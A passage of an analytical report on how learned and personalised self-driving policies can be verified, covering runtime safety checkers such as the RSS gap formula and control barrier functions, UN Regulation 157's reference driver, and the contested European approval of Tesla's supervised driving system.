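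| Evidence | Five profiles | 100,000 personal heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of object detection in the frozen part | carry over | carry over |
| Scenario library and image generator | carry over | carry over |
| A braking proof for each | 5,215 GPU-hours | 104 million GPU-hours |
| 300 simulated runs for each | 1,500 runs | 30 million runs |
| 275 million miles without a death for each | 1.4 billion miles | 27.5 trillion miles |

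Owners could not drive far enough to verify their own adapted models on the road. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would need almost 23,000 years, and all 100,000 owners would together need to drive about nine times the distance that Americans drive in a year. The proofs would also take far more computation than the table suggests, because a real driving network is much larger than the one in the braking study.

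A manufacturer can manage five profiles, but only if it keeps a separate record for each. If the five share 275 million miles equally without a death, their average death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Each profile has driven only 55 million of those miles, so the limit on its own rate is about 5.5. An aggressive profile could therefore have a death rate five times the limit on the average and still have no recorded deaths.

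Simulation is the only method in the table that works for individual owners. At one minute each, the 30 million runs would take 500,000 hours of computing, which 1,000 machines could finish in three weeks. But 300 runs without a failure show only that a head fails less than 1 per cent of the time in those scenarios. A head with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, so if 1,000 owners had such heads, about 50 of the heads would pass.

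The manufacturer could also test the personalisation method instead of every head it produces. If it tested 300 randomly chosen heads thoroughly and all were safe, it could be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of heads made the same way are unsafe. Up to 1,000 owners could still have an unsafe car, and the test would not identify them. The heads most likely to be unsafe may belong to the drivers with the most unusual recordings, and a random sample would miss most of those drivers.

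### A small change to a frozen network

A manufacturer could reasonably object that this treats every personal version as a new car. Most of the weights are the same, so the car detects the same objects and makes the same detection errors. If the original policy clears every obstacle in a test by at least a metre, and the personal version's path never differs from the original's by more than 20 centimetres, the personal version must clear them too, so the manufacturer doesn't need to repeat that test.

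This argument is sound if the 20-centimetre limit applies to the path the car actually drives. A limit on each plan is easier to impose but weaker, because small differences build up. In Ghalan and colleagues' formula, the drift grows with the square of the speed, so a steering error of 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph, but an error of only about 0.07 degrees does so at 30 metres per second. A working policy would normally correct such an error as the car drifts, but the fine-tuning may have changed that correction.

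Limiting how much the weights change gives even weaker assurance, because nobody can tell from a small change in weights how much the driving will change. Dong and colleagues altered only the trajectory head, but the failure rate on their own routes rose from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, an increase of almost half. The increase could be due to chance, and it would take thousands of runs to find out.

The objection is strongest when the manufacturer changes one measurable quantity, such as the following gap, in a known direction. If the car keeps a gap of 2 seconds instead of 1.5 and otherwise drives the same way, it has more room whenever the car in front brakes, so the earlier braking tests remain valid as a worst case. The engineers could concentrate on new problems the longer gap creates, such as other drivers cutting in.

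Driver capability suits this approach better than driving style. A policy that always leaves enough room for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react also leaves enough for anyone who reacts faster and brakes at least as hard. A manufacturer could therefore verify three versions, for reaction times of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and give each driver the version for the next slower time, so a driver who needs 1.2 seconds would get the 1.5-second version. If each proof took as much computation as in the braking study, all three would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, however many owners there are. Driving styles cannot be ordered this way, because a driver who likes quick lane changes may also like long gaps, and evidence for one combination of preferences does not cover another.

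## Safety limits enforced outside the network

A manufacturer that cannot verify every personal version of a network can put the same runtime limit around all of them. In a doer-checker design, the network proposes a path and a simpler component checks it against stated rules. If the path breaks a rule, the checker trims it or substitutes another. The rules do not depend on the network's weights, so if the checker also has its own inputs, tests of it still apply after the network changes. Guan and colleagues count safety filters among the structures that many influential end-to-end systems retain, but they list runtime safety assurance as an open problem.

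### A formula for the minimum gap

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with one car following another in a single lane. The car in front suddenly brakes hard, and the car behind takes a moment to respond. With *v* for the speed of the car behind and *v*ₗ for the leader's speed, the gap must be at least

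- minimum gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. The other four terms are assumptions about the two cars:

- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the following car may take before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the hardest it might accelerate during that time, since it may have been speeding up when the leader braked.
- *b* is the least braking it will apply afterwards.
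- *B* is the hardest the leader will brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 and *B* is 8.

| Part of the formula | ρ = 0.8 s | ρ = 1.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at the original speed before braking | 24.0 m | 54.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.6 m | 3.2 m |
| Braking distance from the higher speed | 124.8 m | 141.1 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
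| Minimum gap | 93 m | 142 m |

An extra second of response time adds 49 metres to the gap. This is more than the 30 metres the car covers in a second at its original speed because, in the formula, the car accelerates throughout the extra second and then has to stop from a higher speed.

Once the gap becomes too short, the following car may accelerate at up to *a* for at most ρ. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. This rule prevents a rear-end collision because, each time the gap becomes too short, it was long enough just before, and that length covers the worst case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal theorems for one car following another and for two cars driving towards each other.

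With several cars nearby, the checker calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest of these limits. RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres.

As in Gipps's model, the protection fails if the leader brakes harder than *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite *B* would remove this risk, but the car would then have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example with a 0.8-second response, that would lengthen the gap from 93 to 149 metres. They want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about other people.

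### A supervising driver's reaction time in the formula

ρ is normally the automated car's response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that such a car usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively, so it can use a shorter ρ and a higher *b*. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the minimum gap in the example is only 31 metres.

An engineer could instead enter the reaction time of the person supervising the car. The formula's developers do not propose this use, but it would restore a capability setting without changing the network. The two drivers in the earlier example, with reaction times of 0.8 and 1.8 seconds, would get the gaps of 93 and 142 metres in the table. The limit would apply whatever gap the network had learned or the driver preferred.

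The value of *b* could likewise represent how hard the driver brakes. For the driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds, raising *b* from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap from 93 to 52 metres. The formula does not account for how precisely the driver steers.

Applying the longer limit strictly would make the car unpleasant to ride in. If another car merges 50 metres ahead at the same speed, a checker set for the slower driver and braking immediately at 4 m/s² would slow the car from 108 to about 76 km/h before the gap was safe again. A checker set for the quicker driver would stop braking at about 90 km/h. An engineer could avoid much of this discomfort by using two limits. The checker would brake firmly if the gap was shorter than the automated car needs. If the gap was long enough for the automated car but too short for its driver, the checker would only ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow.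 The driver would have too little room for a few seconds after each merge, which may be acceptable.

The extra room helps if the network fails to brake for a car that the system has been tracking, but not if the system never detected the car. The driver must still brake in time, which some of the drivers on the test track did not do.

### Replacing or trimming the plan

The most drastic response to a bad plan is to hand the car to a fallback controller simple enough to verify. The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If the system checks every tenth of a second, the car may travel another 3 metres before the switch, so the switching threshold must be at least 78 metres from a stationary obstacle.

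*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a version in which the fallback has its own reduced perception and planning, and runs all the time so that it is ready to take over. In a Level 2 car, the fallback may be the driver. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system responds to a detected failure by returning control to the driver, whereas a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition. If a Level 2 system failed in the earlier braking example, the slower driver would need control 129 metres before the obstacle.

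A control barrier function trims the network's command instead of replacing it. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the car is within its limit and zero at the limit, and the filter then requires that

- rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number. The safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* is the gap minus 1.8 times the car's speed, the condition becomes

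- acceleration ≤ [(leader's speed − own speed) + α*h*] / 1.8

Suppose the car is doing 30 metres per second, the car ahead is doing 28, the gap is 60 metres and α is 0.5 per second. Then *h* is 6 metres and the car may accelerate at up to 0.56 m/s². If the network outputs 1 m/s², the filter lowers the command to 0.56, and if it outputs 0.3, the filter passes it unchanged. At a gap of 56 metres, *h* is 2 metres and the car has to brake at 0.56 m/s² or more. The correction therefore begins early and gently, but the guarantee fails if the formula requires more braking than the car can produce.

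*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested such a filter on a deliberately undertrained policy. In four simulated scenarios, the policy alone averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions. With the filter, it had none. The test covered twenty 30-second runs, five per scenario. With so few runs, the filtered policy could still collide in up to about 14 per cent of similar runs, but the drop in collisions is far too large to be chance.

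These filters add little delay. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that a filter around three adaptive-cruise policies with fixed weights took an average of 1.6 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor. The policies were much smaller than a camera-based planner, and the paper does not claim the same speed on a car's own computer. It also states that its results do not show that the emergency fallback keeps the car safe.

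The corrections can also come from a learned component. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) adds one that corrects a driving policy without changing the policy itself. In a hazard replayed from real traffic, a vehicle entered from the side as the car approached a red light. The original policy collided, but three brief corrections let the car pass safely, with the original policy taking back control after each. Omitting either of the first two corrections led to a crash, while omitting the third only reduced the clearance. But if a network decides when and how to correct the car, engineers need evidence that this network is safe too.

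### Mobileye, Nvidia and Waymo

Mobileye, Nvidia and Waymo all describe a safety component outside the main driving network, but they mean different things by it. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) contrasts the company's mix of specialised components with a single end-to-end model, and says that RSS contains safety principles the system does not have to learn. Mobileye (2026) still calls RSS foundational to its vehicles' architecture and says it helps keep their decisions within verifiable boundaries.

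NVIDIA runs a conventional driving stack in parallel with the learned one. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes how the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end system with a "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the classical stack adds guardrails. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes parallel stacks in the S-Class, which is also designed to support future robotaxis.

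A parallel stack can do more than a distance rule because it can propose a complete path, but it brings back much of the hand-written software that end-to-end learning was meant to replace. Nvidia has not explained in its announcements how the car chooses between the two stacks when they disagree. That choice largely determines whether the second stack prevents a crash or causes needless braking.

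Waymo's driverless cars have a separate validation layer. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer compares every proposed path with physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The textbook design uses a small, fully readable checker, but Waymo's layer is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning. Even if the constraints are easy to state, the method that judges whether a path meets them may be hard to verify.

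Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. His view is informed, since Waymo says it has tried such systems, but Axios points out that the company also has a commercial interest in raising the standard for newer rivals.

### Collisions and needless braking

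The companies' crash records do not show how much their checkers contribute to safety. Waymo (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles. That figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and driving network. To measure the validation layer's effect, Waymo would have to compare the same network with and without it, presumably in simulation.

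*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a collision-risk monitor for the planner UniAD in simulated near-crashes. When the estimated risk reaches a threshold, the car brakes to a standstill at up to 6 m/s². One version of the monitor reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. With that version, the share was 0.6 per cent for stationary obstacles, 14.8 per cent for vehicles from the side and 55.6 per cent for vehicles approaching head-on. Braking alone often cannot prevent a head-on collision, because the other vehicle keeps coming.

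These rates don't measure needless braking in ordinary traffic. A monitor that stopped the car at the start of every run might score very well, because braking stays on until the run ends. A fair test would also include many uneventful drives and count how often the car stopped unnecessarily.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) examines both abruptness and progress. It compares RSS with a design that has several driving channels and switches to the one with the least risky plan. In simulation, RSS's interventions needed braking at 8 m/s². The three-channel version needed braking that hard in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 m/s. In the tests where an object stayed in front of the car, RSS also failed to keep the car available for further driving. Those tests favour a design that can choose another path over one that mostly restores distance by braking.

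### Shared perception

A checker can enforce a gap only to objects it has detected. If it gets its list of objects from the network it is checking, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same encoders feed the part of the model that generates paths and the part that produces signals for validating them. The validation layer, which Waymo calls separate, may well catch many planning errors, but the post does not describe separate perception for it.

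A checker that shares the driving model's perception can still help when the error is in planning. A simulated crash test compared UniAD with a simple rule that braked for any object UniAD detected in a corridor ahead. UniAD collided less often than the rule in head-on and side scenarios, but more often with stationary obstacles. Its detections of stationary obstacles were evidently good enough for the rule to brake more often than UniAD's planner did.

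Independent sensing addresses the other kind of error. Mobileye uses one perception system based only on cameras and another based on lidar and radar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if two independent systems each fail once in 10,000 hours, both fail together only once in 100 million. This result depends on the systems being independent. If 1 per cent of each system's failures had a cause that also made the other fail, such as heavy spray, joint failures would occur about once in a million hours.

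Extra sensors can also cause more false alarms. If one channel reports a nonexistent obstacle once in a million checks and makes 20 checks a second, the car will brake needlessly about every 14 hours. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a system related to the one in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. The system calculates a safety constraint separately from each sensor channel and switches to a fallback path only when at least two constraints are violated. This reduces missed obstacles and needless emergency stops, but the car will ignore a real obstacle that only one channel has seen.

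The 2020 paper treats missed objects as the main safety concern, because needless braking causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. But many drivers follow too closely, and the driver from the first example, whose headway is shorter than her reaction time, could easily hit a car that stopped for a false alarm.

### Timid driving and poor judgement

Strict limits reduce how many cars a road can carry. If 5-metre-long cars travelling at 30 metres per second all kept a gap of 142 metres, a lane would carry about 730 cars an hour. With gaps of 93 metres it would carry about 1,100, and with the two-second rule about 1,660. In dense traffic, other drivers will also move into a 142-metre gap, and each one shortens it again.

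Mobileye accepts that a safer driving policy is not always a better one. Its example is a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could appear at any moment. A car that allowed for this would have to drive so slowly that it would block the street. Someone therefore has to decide which risks are reasonable, and a formula can only apply that decision.

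A limit on gaps and speeds also leaves most driving decisions to the network. It can stop the car from pulling out into a gap that is too small, but it cannot choose the right lane or recognise that another driver is offering to let the car in. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports on the company's plan to add a slower layer that interprets such situations. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the developers of RSS, gave the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals to a car to wait or change course. The safety system can keep the car from hitting the officer, but it does not interpret the signal. A car that misreads the signal and stays where it is can block the road indefinitely without breaking a distance limit.

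## What regulators and safety cases accept as evidence

Regulators have to approve or refuse a driving system even if nobody can explain how it works. The UN rules for automated lane keeping compare the car with an explicit driver model with a fixed reaction time. The UN rules for supervised driving limit what the system may do, and Tesla says its learned policy cannot work within all those limits. Tesla has offered European regulators crash statistics as evidence that the car is safe anyway.

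### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires that the car cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable, using a simulated driver who is meant to be competent and careful. This reference driver faces a car that cuts in, a car ahead that moves aside to reveal a slower one, or a car ahead that brakes. The response to a car cutting in has four stages:

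| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices the other car | when it is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s later |
| Reaches full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s later |

The reference driver therefore starts to brake 1.15 seconds after noticing the danger. At 30 metres per second, stopping takes about 103 metres: 34.5 before braking starts, 9 because the braking force takes time to build up, and 59 for the braking itself. In the earlier example, where the need to act became visible 110 metres from an obstacle, this driver would stop about 7 metres before the obstacle.

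Engineers can simulate each situation with many different speeds and gaps. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever the reference driver does, but a collision counts as unpreventable if the reference driver crashes. A reference driver with slower reactions would therefore make the test easier to pass.

For cars that cut in, the regulation also has a formula based on a much faster response. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

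- time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that responds in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres, to avoid a collision. The reference driver would need about 21 metres, but that distance is measured from an earlier moment, when the other car starts to drift.

The reference driver's 1.15-second delay nearly matches the 1.14-second average that Liang and colleagues calculated from takeovers in real cars, but drivers in Level 2 experiments averaged 2.14 seconds. The reference driver is always alert and already driving, so it is a poor model of a competent person who has been supervising for half an hour.

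The model may also be worse than a careful human at anticipating danger. It responds only after the other car has moved 0.375 metres, whereas an experienced driver may see that a lane is about to end and slow down before the other car moves. The test could therefore allow a collision that such a driver would have prevented. A later version of the regulation added a second model, which can start braking gently before the situation becomes critical.

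Both models set a standard for the driving system and do not represent the car's owner, but a regulator could use the same method for supervised driving. Engineers would simulate a driver who needs 1.8 seconds to react and check which of the system's errors that driver could still correct.

The British government has proposed a standard that doesn't set fixed values such as a reaction time. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles would have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Any data about human drivers would have to come from comparable places and circumstances. Somebody would still have to decide which drivers in the data are careful and competent.

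### Tesla's case for exemptions

UN Regulation 171 applies to supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. A manufacturer whose technology conflicts with European vehicle rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. It must explain the conflict, describe the technology's effects on safety, and present test results that prove "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the rules it wants to be exempt from.

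Tesla gives three reasons for the conflict. First, the network learns to imitate good human driving, and its path comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with deterministic rules. Second, many of the regulation's limits prevent manoeuvres that Tesla regards as intuitive and safe. Third, other limits make the system less useful and less comfortable, so fewer people would adopt a system that Tesla believes reduces crashes.

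Apart from the exemption concerning the driver's detected state, Tesla asked for permission to do the following:

- start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor them
- do the same on other roads
- corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation allows
- in certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic

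The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which handled the application, broadly accepts that there is a conflict. In the presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW staff members Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that engineers sometimes cannot practically bind an end-to-end system to specific limits. Traditional tests are also a problem because they assume that repeating a test will give the same result.

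Tesla's first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a network can plan by probability while a separate runtime limit enforces a fixed number. Cornering acceleration is among the easier quantities to limit. Tesla later capped how far above the speed limit European drivers can set the car to go. The other two reasons amount to claims that the car would be less safe or less popular within the limits, and these claims need evidence about driving, regardless of the kind of software used.

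### What the collision figures show

Tesla's main evidence is a comparison of collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The table gives major collisions per million miles, meaning those that set off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds beforehand, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before impact.

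| Road | FSD | Manual, with active safety features | Manual, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.643 |
| Other main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 1.390 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.483 |
| Local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 2.058 |

FSD's rate of major collisions was 45 per cent lower on motorways and 40 to 69 per cent lower on other roads than the rate for manual driving in cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure correction. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

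The last column, against which FSD looks even better, mostly covers early Model S and Model X cars. On motorways, the gap between the two manually driven groups is about four-fifths as large as the gap between that column and FSD. Newer cars and their safety features probably account for much of the gap between the manual groups, and differences between owners may too.

Even the fairer comparison shares the weakness of Tesla's fatigue figures, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and the company could not account for the conditions. Tesla calls the results "observational associations", not causal estimates.

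Tesla did adjust for road type, and its figures show how much such an adjustment can change the result. Across all roads, FSD's major-collision rate is 61 per cent lower than that of manual driving in cars with active safety features. But people use FSD more on motorways, where crashes are rarer. If the manual miles had the same mix of roads as the FSD miles, FSD's rate would be 49 per cent lower.

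Suppose motorway crashes are five times as frequent per mile in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain at night. If drivers did 30 per cent of their manual miles in those conditions but only 5 per cent of their FSD miles, the collision rate with FSD would be about 45 per cent lower even if the system made no difference to safety. An imbalance this large may be unlikely, but Tesla's data cannot rule it out.

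Tesla also reports 74 to 84 per cent fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD in North America. These activations are useful evidence because they are common enough to count quickly. But major collisions on motorways fell by only 45 per cent, so a regulator who relied on emergency braking would expect a larger benefit there than the crash record shows.

Between years, the crash rate fell by about 40 per cent on each of the three types of road other than motorways, though only the fall on urban collector roads was statistically clear. On motorways it rose by 17 per cent, from 29 collisions in 288 million miles to 142 in 1.2 billion, which could easily be chance. Tesla credits software updates with the improvements, so the 2025 figures combine results from several versions of the policy.

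There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineering drivers covered about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system's performance. At North American rates, manually driven cars with active safety features would average one or two collisions, major or minor, over that distance on a similar mix of roads. A system no safer than those drivers would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of having no collisions, and a higher chance in Europe, where Tesla finds that crashes are rarer.

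Tesla ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was one encounter with a feature such as a crossing or a traffic light. Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 per cent. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 tests and did not pass about 77.

To support the speed exemption, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This shows the car usually keeps pace with other drivers, but not whether it should do so when they are speeding, which became one of the main objections to approval.

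### The Dutch approval and the objections to it

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, initially for the Netherlands only. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe, and its specialists reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. They compared the system with recent Teslas that meet European safety rules, which is a stricter comparison than with old cars.

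Besides a check of Tesla's paperwork, the approval process Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe includes an audit of the company, an assessment of its simulation tools and a "driving behaviour exam". After approval, the manufacturer and the authority have to assess how each software update affects the exemptions. Monitoring continues on the road, and RDW now requires monthly rather than yearly reports.

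Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because, according to RDW, manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. RDW's public claims have also varied. In its statement on the April approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring, but in June it said "at least as safe". RDW also warned that the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable, so the North American collision figures are limited as evidence about the version it approved.

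By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This record is more encouraging than the one from Tesla's engineering drivers because ordinary customers drove these cars. However, its value depends on what "relevant" means, which RDW's explanation does not define.

In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and lane-departure systems already prevent. It points to American investigations into whether FSD detects when glare has impaired its cameras, and into cars that ran red lights. It also cites a finding by American crash investigators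 that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

ETSC sent RDW nine questions. In one, it asked for measurements of how hands-off driving affects drivers' reaction times, and in another, it asked how RDW assessed overreliance after days, weeks or months of use. These two are probably the most important for a driver who reacts slowly. RDW's June explanation gives the hours and distances it tested, but no reaction times.

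The letter also objects to the procedure. If the EU authorises the system, Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to begin adapting the general rules. A decision about one manufacturer could therefore change the rules for all of them, yet the committee that votes on it meets in private. ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)” — questions to answer before recognising the approval* (2026) asked national ministers to wait for public answers from "someone other than the manufacturer". Later that month, ETSC cited a Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW says it verified the data independently.

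### What the member states have decided

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Italy became the twelfth country to permit the system. Those twelve countries have nearly 30 per cent of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

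Some governments ran tests of their own. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reports that Flanders planned a test of about 5,000 kilometres. That could reveal if a car misreads Belgian road signs, but it is far too short to measure a crash rate. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports that in France, engineers from the testing organisation UTAC evaluated two cars without relying only on Tesla's data.

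Most of the public dispute concerned speed. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The French transport minister refused approval in July because the car could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did. A Brussels pedestrian group tested the car on stretches with a 30 km/h limit and found that it exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of them.

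An Estonian official had the same concern, but said the country approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are fully responsible. Holding the driver responsible for an error doesn't show that the driver could have corrected it in time.

Tesla made concessions beyond lowering the speed margin. Ta Nea's *Tesla* (2026) reports that it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and strengthened driver monitoring. In September, Tesla also reported that European customers had 4.1 times fewer accidents with the system than in manual driving. The figures covered 100 million kilometres in five countries, but Clubic notes that no independent body had audited them.

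The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission postponed the next meeting to 15 December, and the draft agenda allows for a vote. On 4 December the French transport minister said France would vote in favour, though his ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and countries will have to withdraw the approvals based on it.

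### Driverless cars and the American approach

The EU has a separate law for driverless cars, Regulation 2022/1426, because they cannot rely on a supervising human. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses how this law deals with opacity. It extends a standard account of why people cannot understand an algorithm by adding a source of opacity specific to vehicles, which is that some behaviour emerges only when the system operates in an open physical environment. Inspecting every weight would not reveal this behaviour, because part of its cause is outside the network.

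Eriksson identifies three responses in the regulation. The manufacturer restricts the car to a stated domain, such as certain roads and weather. Scenario tests then assess the whole system's behaviour without examining how each component works. Finally, road tests and monitoring after release continue the assessment on roads the public is already using.

He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public have become subjects in an experiment that keeps getting extended. The criticism is fair as a description, since no test before release can cover everything a car will meet. But monitoring after release would be sensible even for a system that people understood perfectly. Whether the experiment is acceptable depends on how much evidence the manufacturer must have before it starts and whether a regulator can stop it quickly.

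The UN's new regulations for fully autonomous driving take a similar approach. They combine the manufacturer's safety case with audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the federal safety agency, NHTSA, investigates afterwards. Manufacturers can therefore release a learned policy to customers without the exemption that Tesla needed in Europe. ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe* (2025) describes one such investigation, opened after cars reportedly ran red lights or changed lanes against the flow of traffic. It reportedly covers almost 2.9 million Teslas. The American approach produces evidence from customers sooner, but it exposes other road users to risk while the agency collects that evidence.

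### How a safety case treats a trained network

A safety case is the manufacturer's argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Three documents are particularly relevant to a learned policy:

- ISO 21448, the standard for systems that misread a scene without malfunctioning, also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how engineers choose and check training data and how they argue that a trained component is safe enough.
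- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, without prescribing a technology or a pass mark. It also expects the manufacturer to measure whether the claims in the case still hold once the vehicle is in use.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to make the known hazards less dangerous and to discover the unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazards are difficult to discover when the driving policy is learned, because the policy is opaque.

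Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue that a vision-language-action model will stop for a stationary vehicle on a motorway. The claim depends on several smaller ones:

- the network detects the vehicle
- the planned path stops short of it
- the brakes carry out the plan
- if one of these fails, a runtime limit or the driver prevents the collision

A safety case needs separate evidence for each claim. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, often planned a path into an obstacle that its activations represented, so a safety case that cited only those activations to show that the model avoids obstacles would have reached a false conclusion.

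The model's written reasons are weak evidence for the second claim because they can disagree with the path. Closed-loop tests of the braking would be much stronger evidence.

The last claim depends on who is driving. If the safety case assumes that the driver brakes within 1.15 seconds, it does not cover a driver who takes 1.8 seconds. The manufacturer could show that the car leaves enough room for slower drivers, add a runtime limit that works without the driver's input, or exclude slower drivers from the stated use. Excluding them would be hard to enforce, since owners rarely know their reaction time.

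Fine-tuning the model to a driver would not affect the claim about the brakes, but the manufacturer would have to show again that the claim about the planned path holds. Writing the safety case as separate claims makes it easier to see which tests to repeat.

### Results without an explanation

The underlying dispute is whether good results can make up for not understanding how the network produces them. The case that they can is strong. Examiners license human drivers without examining how their brains work, and regulators have approved medicines based on trials before anyone knew how the medicines worked. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops, however the network reached that decision. If the system halves serious crashes, refusing it until researchers can explain the network would allow preventable deaths, and current interpretability methods are far from providing that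 explanation.

A short driving test works for people partly because examiners already know a great deal about them, so the same test is less informative about a network. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for one in a blue coat, but an examiner cannot assume this of a network. Medicines are a better comparison because their effects can be just as surprising, although patients take the same tablet that was tested in the trial, while a driving policy may change several times a year.

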